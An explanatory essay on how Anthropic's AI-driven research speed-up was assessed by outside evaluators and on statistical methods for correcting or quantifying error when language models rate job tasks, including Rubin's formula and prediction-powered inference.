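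Outside raters could take a random sample of the tasks, read the original records and assign levels without seeing Claude's. The employees who did the work could describe what the records leave out, such as an hour spent repairing an agent's code. The outside raters should also check the list of tasks, because Claude's ratings can't correct for work that never appeared in a Slack message. Epoch AI has published its own taxonomy of AI research tasks, which it calls a best first attempt. A shared list like this would make companies easier to compare.

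Anthropic has begun to let outsiders assess how much its AI research is accelerating. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines results instead of rating tasks again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

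That doesn't confirm the 26%. If the tasks that Claude leads would otherwise take 26% of staff time, and Claude cut that time to nothing while everything else stayed the same, work would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks could account for a larger speed-up. But the speed of research and the growth of benchmark scores are different quantities, and the share of tasks that Claude leads can't be converted into either.

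Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that similar evidence from a staff survey said little about the level of risk, because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Asking the people who do the work is a useful check on a model's rating, but they may also misjudge how much AI helps.

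Outsiders can also reach a different verdict from the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Safety decisions depend on judging whether a model has crossed such a threshold, which is a good reason not to leave that judgement to the developer's own staff and models.

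Readers still can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help others speed up, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

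Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. They would be well placed to rate a sample of the tasks blind. Even if the records stayed confidential, the evaluators could publish how often they agreed with Claude at each level and what share of the work they rated AL4.

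## How can rater error be corrected or carried into an estimate?

A researcher who can't remove a rater's errors can still show how much those errors affect a result by repeating the analysis with several raters and including their disagreement in the margin of error. If experts have also rated a random sample of the tasks, the researcher can use their ratings to correct the estimate itself. Both methods take extra work, which is worthwhile only if rater error changes what studies conclude.

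### When the choice of rater changes the conclusion

Yin and colleagues' county-level estimates of AI's effect on the labour market changed with the rater, from significantly negative with one model's scores to positive but insignificant with another's. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor describes the second result as a prediction of employment gains, which is too strong because an insignificant estimate is compatible with no effect.

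The article also describes the range of 14% to 51% as a share of occupations. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Northwestern University's account of the same research, describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, which fits the 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure. The share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3% to 51%. Accountants were among the disputed cases. Claude 4.5 gave them a high exposure score, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

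Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of problem leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as deciding which political ideology a text expresses. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, which the team used to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

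The leading models gave a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the small models for half. Most often, they missed a real difference. Even when they found one, they often got its size wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. It approached 70% for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

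Two of the usual safeguards did little. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, and tasks on which human labellers agreed closely carried no less risk than others. By choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a dishonest researcher could have produced a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. These figures are for labelling texts, so the rates for task ratings may be higher or lower.

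Accurate models can still cause false findings if their errors differ between groups. Suppose experts would call 40% of tasks automatable in both banks and hospitals, and a model labels 90% of tasks correctly in each. If its errors in banks are all false alarms and its errors in hospitals are all misses, its labels give rates of 50% for banks and 30% for hospitals. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the errors. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) make the general point in *Large Language Models* that estimates can be biased even when a model's labels are highly accurate. The only remedy they see is to collect validation data and model the errors.

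### One analysis per rater

Without validation data, a researcher can at least check whether the result depends on which model is used. Henseke and colleagues do this by running every analysis once for each of their nine models. Statisticians call this a *multiverse analysis* because it reports the results of many defensible choices instead of one.

Ledingham and colleagues instead average their eight models' scores for each task and use the average as their main measure. This reduces the random error that pulls the estimated effect of exposure towards zero. If a quarter of the variance in each model's scores were random error, a simple regression on one model's scores would recover about 75% of the true effect. Averaging the estimates from nine such regressions would still give about 75%. Averaging the nine models' scores before running the regression would recover about 96%, because most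 of the random error would cancel.

Averaging the models' scores produces a single estimate, so readers can't see whether one model's scores alone would have reversed it. A study can easily report each model's estimate alongside the averaged one. Averaging also can't be relied on to remove errors that follow a pattern, such as overrating all clerical work. Yin and colleagues describe the error in exposure scores as "non-classical", meaning it doesn't behave like random noise. Such errors can shrink an effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign.

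### Rubin's formula

Nine estimates are awkward to quote, so Henseke and colleagues also combine them into one. The combined estimate is their average. For its uncertainty, they borrow a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for surveys with missing answers:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here *m* is the number of raters. *W* is the average of the squared standard errors from the separate analyses, and measures the uncertainty from limited data on workers or jobs. *B* is the variance of the *m* estimates around their average, and measures how much the result depends on the rater. The extra *B*/*m* accounts for having only *m* analyses.

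In Rubin's original use, a statistician fills in the missing answers several times with plausible values, analyses each completed data set and combines the results. Henseke and colleagues replace the filled-in data sets with the nine models' ratings. They also report the share of the total variance that comes from the raters:

rater share = (1 + 1/m) × B ÷ total variance

### Pay and job adverts

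Henseke and colleagues used data on 279,709 employees to apply this method to whether the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations in Britain changed after 2022. They also applied it to whether British employers posted fewer new job adverts in more exposed occupations. Both analyses compare occupations that are an interquartile range apart in exposure, roughly the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The estimates are in logarithms, so −0.020 means about 2% lower.

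| | Pay | New adverts | New adverts, allowing for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate (standard error) | −0.020 (0.007) | −0.147 (0.031) | +0.094 (0.069) |
| Range across the nine models | −0.023 to −0.018 | −0.185 to −0.117 | −0.015 to +0.167 |
| Models with a significant negative estimate | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Models with a significant positive estimate | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Share of variance due to raters | 5% | 92% | 98% |

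We can reproduce the last column from the nine published estimates. Their variance, *B*, is 0.0042. The separate standard errors are about 0.01, so *W* is 0.00009. The total variance is 0.00009 + (10/9) × 0.0042 = 0.0048, and its square root is 0.069.

The pay result hardly depends on the model. For job adverts, controlling for remote work reverses most of the estimates, and the result then depends heavily on which model is used. Ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each show no association, while ratings from each of the other seven models show a precisely estimated positive one.

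Remote work matters so much because the jobs that people can do from home are mostly the exposed ones. Across occupations, the correlation between the two is 0.82, so remote work accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82² = 0.67), and the regression has to rely on the remaining third. Suppose again that a quarter of the variance in a model's scores is error unrelated to remote work. Controlling for remote work removes much of what the models agree about but leaves their disagreements, including this error. The error then makes up about three-quarters of the remaining variance (0.25 ÷ 0.33).

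Henseke and colleagues found a milder version of this when they predicted which workers report using AI. Adding nine existing exposure indices to the regression raised the raters' share of the variance from 38% to 53%. Controlling instead for the worker's use of other digital tools lowered it to 19%.

The rater share can mislead on its own because it also depends on how precise the data are. The advert data have more than 1.2 million combinations of occupation, area and quarter, so sampling error is small and even a slight disagreement between models could make up most of the variance. Here the disagreement is also large in absolute terms. The nine estimates have a standard deviation of 0.065 for adverts with the remote-work control, compared with about 0.0015 for pay. Publishing that standard deviation next to the share would prevent confusion.

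Each model gives a fairly precise estimate for adverts, but the estimates conflict. The combined estimate, +0.094 with a standard error of 0.069, is also easy to misread on its own as a sign that the data are too noisy to show anything.

Henseke and colleagues call their use of Rubin's formula a heuristic. The nine models are not a random sample from a defined population of models, so there is no formal guarantee that the resulting interval would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval also leaves out any bias that all nine models share. Henseke and colleagues therefore treat the separate estimates and their range as the main evidence and the combined figure as a summary.

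Agreement between the nine models on pay doesn't show that AI caused the change either. The pay gap narrowed between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, stayed level in 2023, and began to narrow again in 2024. The timing of the second narrowing would fit the gradual spread of AI, but Henseke and colleagues say their design can't identify AI's effect.

Yin and her coauthors raise a more basic objection, quoted by Northwestern University, that the method is circular because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. They recommend publishing results from several models, but those results would still all be AI opinions about AI, so answering the objection requires evidence that doesn't come from the models.

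### Correcting a share with expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a model's ratings of every item with expert ratings of a random sample. The sample shows how far the model's average is from the experts', and the researcher subtracts that difference from the model's overall figure:

corrected share = models' share of all tasks + (experts' share of the sample − models' share of the sample)

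In an invented example, a panel of models calls 50% of the 18,796 O*NET tasks automatable. Experts rate a random sample of 300 tasks, without seeing the models' ratings, and call 44% of them automatable. The models call 52% of the same 300 tasks automatable, which is 8 points too many by the experts' standard. The corrected share is

50% + (44% − 52%) = 42%

The result is lower than the experts' own 44% because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of automatable tasks than the full list, at least according to the models (52% against 50%). The models' ratings of the other 18,496 tasks make it possible to correct for this difference.

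Suppose that the models said yes and the experts no on 43 of the 300 tasks, and that the reverse happened on 19. If we score yes as 1 and no as 0, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The standard errors are then

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 44% | √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 300) = 0.029 |
| Models corrected by experts | 42% | 0.45 ÷ √300 = 0.026 |

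The models rated every task, so their 50% figure adds no sampling error. Experts working alone would need to rate about 365 tasks to reach a standard error of 0.026, so the models' 18,796 ratings add a modest amount of precision, equivalent to about 65 more expert labels.

The gain can also be negative. If the models and experts disagreed on more than about a quarter of the tasks, with the same 8-point gap overall, the corrected share would be less precise than the experts' 44%. A common refinement avoids this by giving the models' ratings a weight:

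corrected share = experts' share of the sample + weight × (models' share of all tasks − models' share of the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the models' ratings. The best weight depends on how well those ratings predict the experts'. In this example it is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 44% + 0.59 × (50% − 52%) = 42.8%, with a standard error of 0.023.

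The correction also makes the estimate less dependent on the choice of model. Suppose a more lenient panel rates 65% of all tasks as automatable, and 66% of the 300 in the sample. The same formula gives a corrected share of 65% + (44% − 66%) = 43%. The correction narrows the gap between the two panels from 15 points to 1.

### What the sample has to look like

The correction requires a random sample, or a researcher who knows each task's chance of selection and weights for it. In the delegability index of Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, people also rated 300 of the tasks, and the share they put at L2 or above was 9 percentage points higher than the models' share. That sample deliberately covered every major occupational group, while the published figure of 35.2% weights tasks by how much employment they represent around the world. The 9-point difference would need the same weights before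 anyone could add it to the published figure.

Researchers also need to avoid tuning the prompt on the sample. Otherwise the difference would be smaller in the sample than in the full list, and the correction would be too small.

Correcting the overall share, even if done well, doesn't correct the scores of individual occupations. For example, the models might overrate office clerks by 20 points and underrate nurses by 5. A sample of 300 tasks is too small to reveal either error, since it contains fewer than one task for every three O*NET occupations. A researcher with such a sample can publish a corrected national figure but can't correct the ranking of jobs.

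Statisticians have developed related corrections for regressions, and Baumann and colleagues tested two of them using various ways of choosing which items humans labelled. The corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

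A hundred human labels will also miss many real effects because the sample is small. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise choosing a method according to which error would be worse. Someone about to announce that AI has cut employment should worry most about a false positive and might rely only on the human labels. A missed effect could be worse for someone screening occupations for signs of trouble.

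### How many labels can the models save?

Lyu and Thompson report a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A study that needed 600 expert labels would still need at least 300. This is a serious limit for a developer evaluating its newest model, because there may be no more accurate judge. But the proof concerns grading a model's outputs, so it doesn't directly limit how many expert labels a model can save when it rates task descriptions.

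Lyu and Thompson found much smaller savings in their audit of judges that grade work outputs. They first tried *calibration*, which uses worker ratings to convert each judge's scores to the workers' scale. If workers give an average of 6.5 to the outputs that a judge scores 4, calibration changes the 4 to 6.5. They fitted this conversion on some tasks and tested it on others.

Calibration removed almost all of the average error, leaving at most 0.003 points on the nine-point scale for every judge with near-complete coverage. But the best judge's calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. The typical error in predicting a rating was 1.85 points, only slightly less than the 1.94 points from predicting the workers' average every time.

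Scores that predict so little can't save many labels. If a model's scores explain a share *R*² of the variance in the expert ratings, even the best weight can reduce the standard error only by

1 − √(1 − R²)

With an *R*² of 0.085, the reduction is 4.3%, so 300 labels would give the precision of about 328. In Lyu and Thompson's tests, the main version of the method was typically no more precise than human labels alone, and its intervals were wider at every sample size. A simpler version with a tuned weight changed the estimate's standard deviation by −4% to +2%.

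This result may be too pessimistic for task ratings, because only one worker rated each output in the audit and no judge can predict one person's random variation. In Gan's audit, the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four people's ratings, which gives an *R*² of 0.65 and would reduce the standard error by about 41%. Part of the difference comes from paying four people per task. Researchers can estimate *R*² from a small pilot before deciding whether to use the models' ratings this way.

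### Why calibrated scores still give wrong shares

Calibration can correct a judge's average score and still leave the share of scores above a pass mark wrong. Suppose a judge can't tell five case summaries apart, and workers rate them 5, 5, 8, 8 and 8. The workers' average is 6.8, so a well-calibrated judge gives all five a 6.8. With a pass mark of 7, workers accept three of the five summaries and the judge accepts none.

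A calibrated score predicts the average rating for outputs the judge can't tell apart, and averages vary less than the individual ratings behind them. The less a judge distinguishes between outputs, the more its calibrated scores cluster around the overall average. In the audit, the workers' average rating was 6.97, just below the pass mark, so many calibrated scores fell on the wrong side of the mark. The share of outputs that passed on calibrated scores typically differed from the share that passed on the workers' ratings by 10.7 percentage points.

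The solution is to calibrate the quantity the study will publish. The researcher predicts the probability that a worker would give at least a 7, rather than the rating itself, and averages the probabilities. In the example, the judge would give each summary a probability of 60%, and the average would match the workers' share. In Lyu and Thompson's data, this reduced the error to at most 0.1 points.

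A method that ignored the judge did about as well as the calibrated judge. It took the share of acceptable outputs among the labelled tasks and assumed the same share for the rest. So a correct overall share after calibration is no evidence that the judge contributed anything. To show that the judge helped, a study has to compare the calibrated estimate with one from the labelled sample alone.

The same problem affects any index that averages ratings and then applies a cut-off, including counts of high-risk tasks. If experts rate a sample of tasks for such an index, the researcher should record whether each expert would put each task above the cut-off and calibrate the models' ratings to those answers.

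### When the experts are wrong

All of these corrections move the models' figure towards the experts', so they can't remove an error in the expert labels. We can see this by writing each share in the prediction-powered formula as the truth plus an error. The models' average error appears once in the full list and once, with the opposite sign, in the sample, so it cancels except for sampling error. The experts' error appears only once, and nothing cancels it:

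corrected share = true share + experts' average error + sampling error

Suppose the true share of automatable tasks in the invented example is 34%, and the experts overestimate it by 8 percentage points because they have seen impressive demonstrations but have never tried to use AI for the work. The corrected estimate of 42% has a 95% interval of about 37% to 47%, which excludes the true share. With 3,000 expert labels instead of 300, the interval would shrink to about 40% to 44%, making the wrong estimate look more certain.

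Showing experts the models' ratings creates a different error. If anchoring moved the experts halfway towards the models, they would call 48% of the sampled tasks automatable instead of 44%. The corrected share would be 50% + (48% − 52%) = 46%, which would remove only half of the models' overestimate relative to the experts' own judgement.

For capability, the formula's labels could be test results instead of opinions: a team could have an AI agent attempt a random sample of the tasks and record which ones it completes. The corrected share would then estimate what proportion of all the tasks that agent can complete, without assuming that experts can predict it. Serious failures are usually too rare for such trials to measure risk, so a correction for risk would have to rely on expert judgement.
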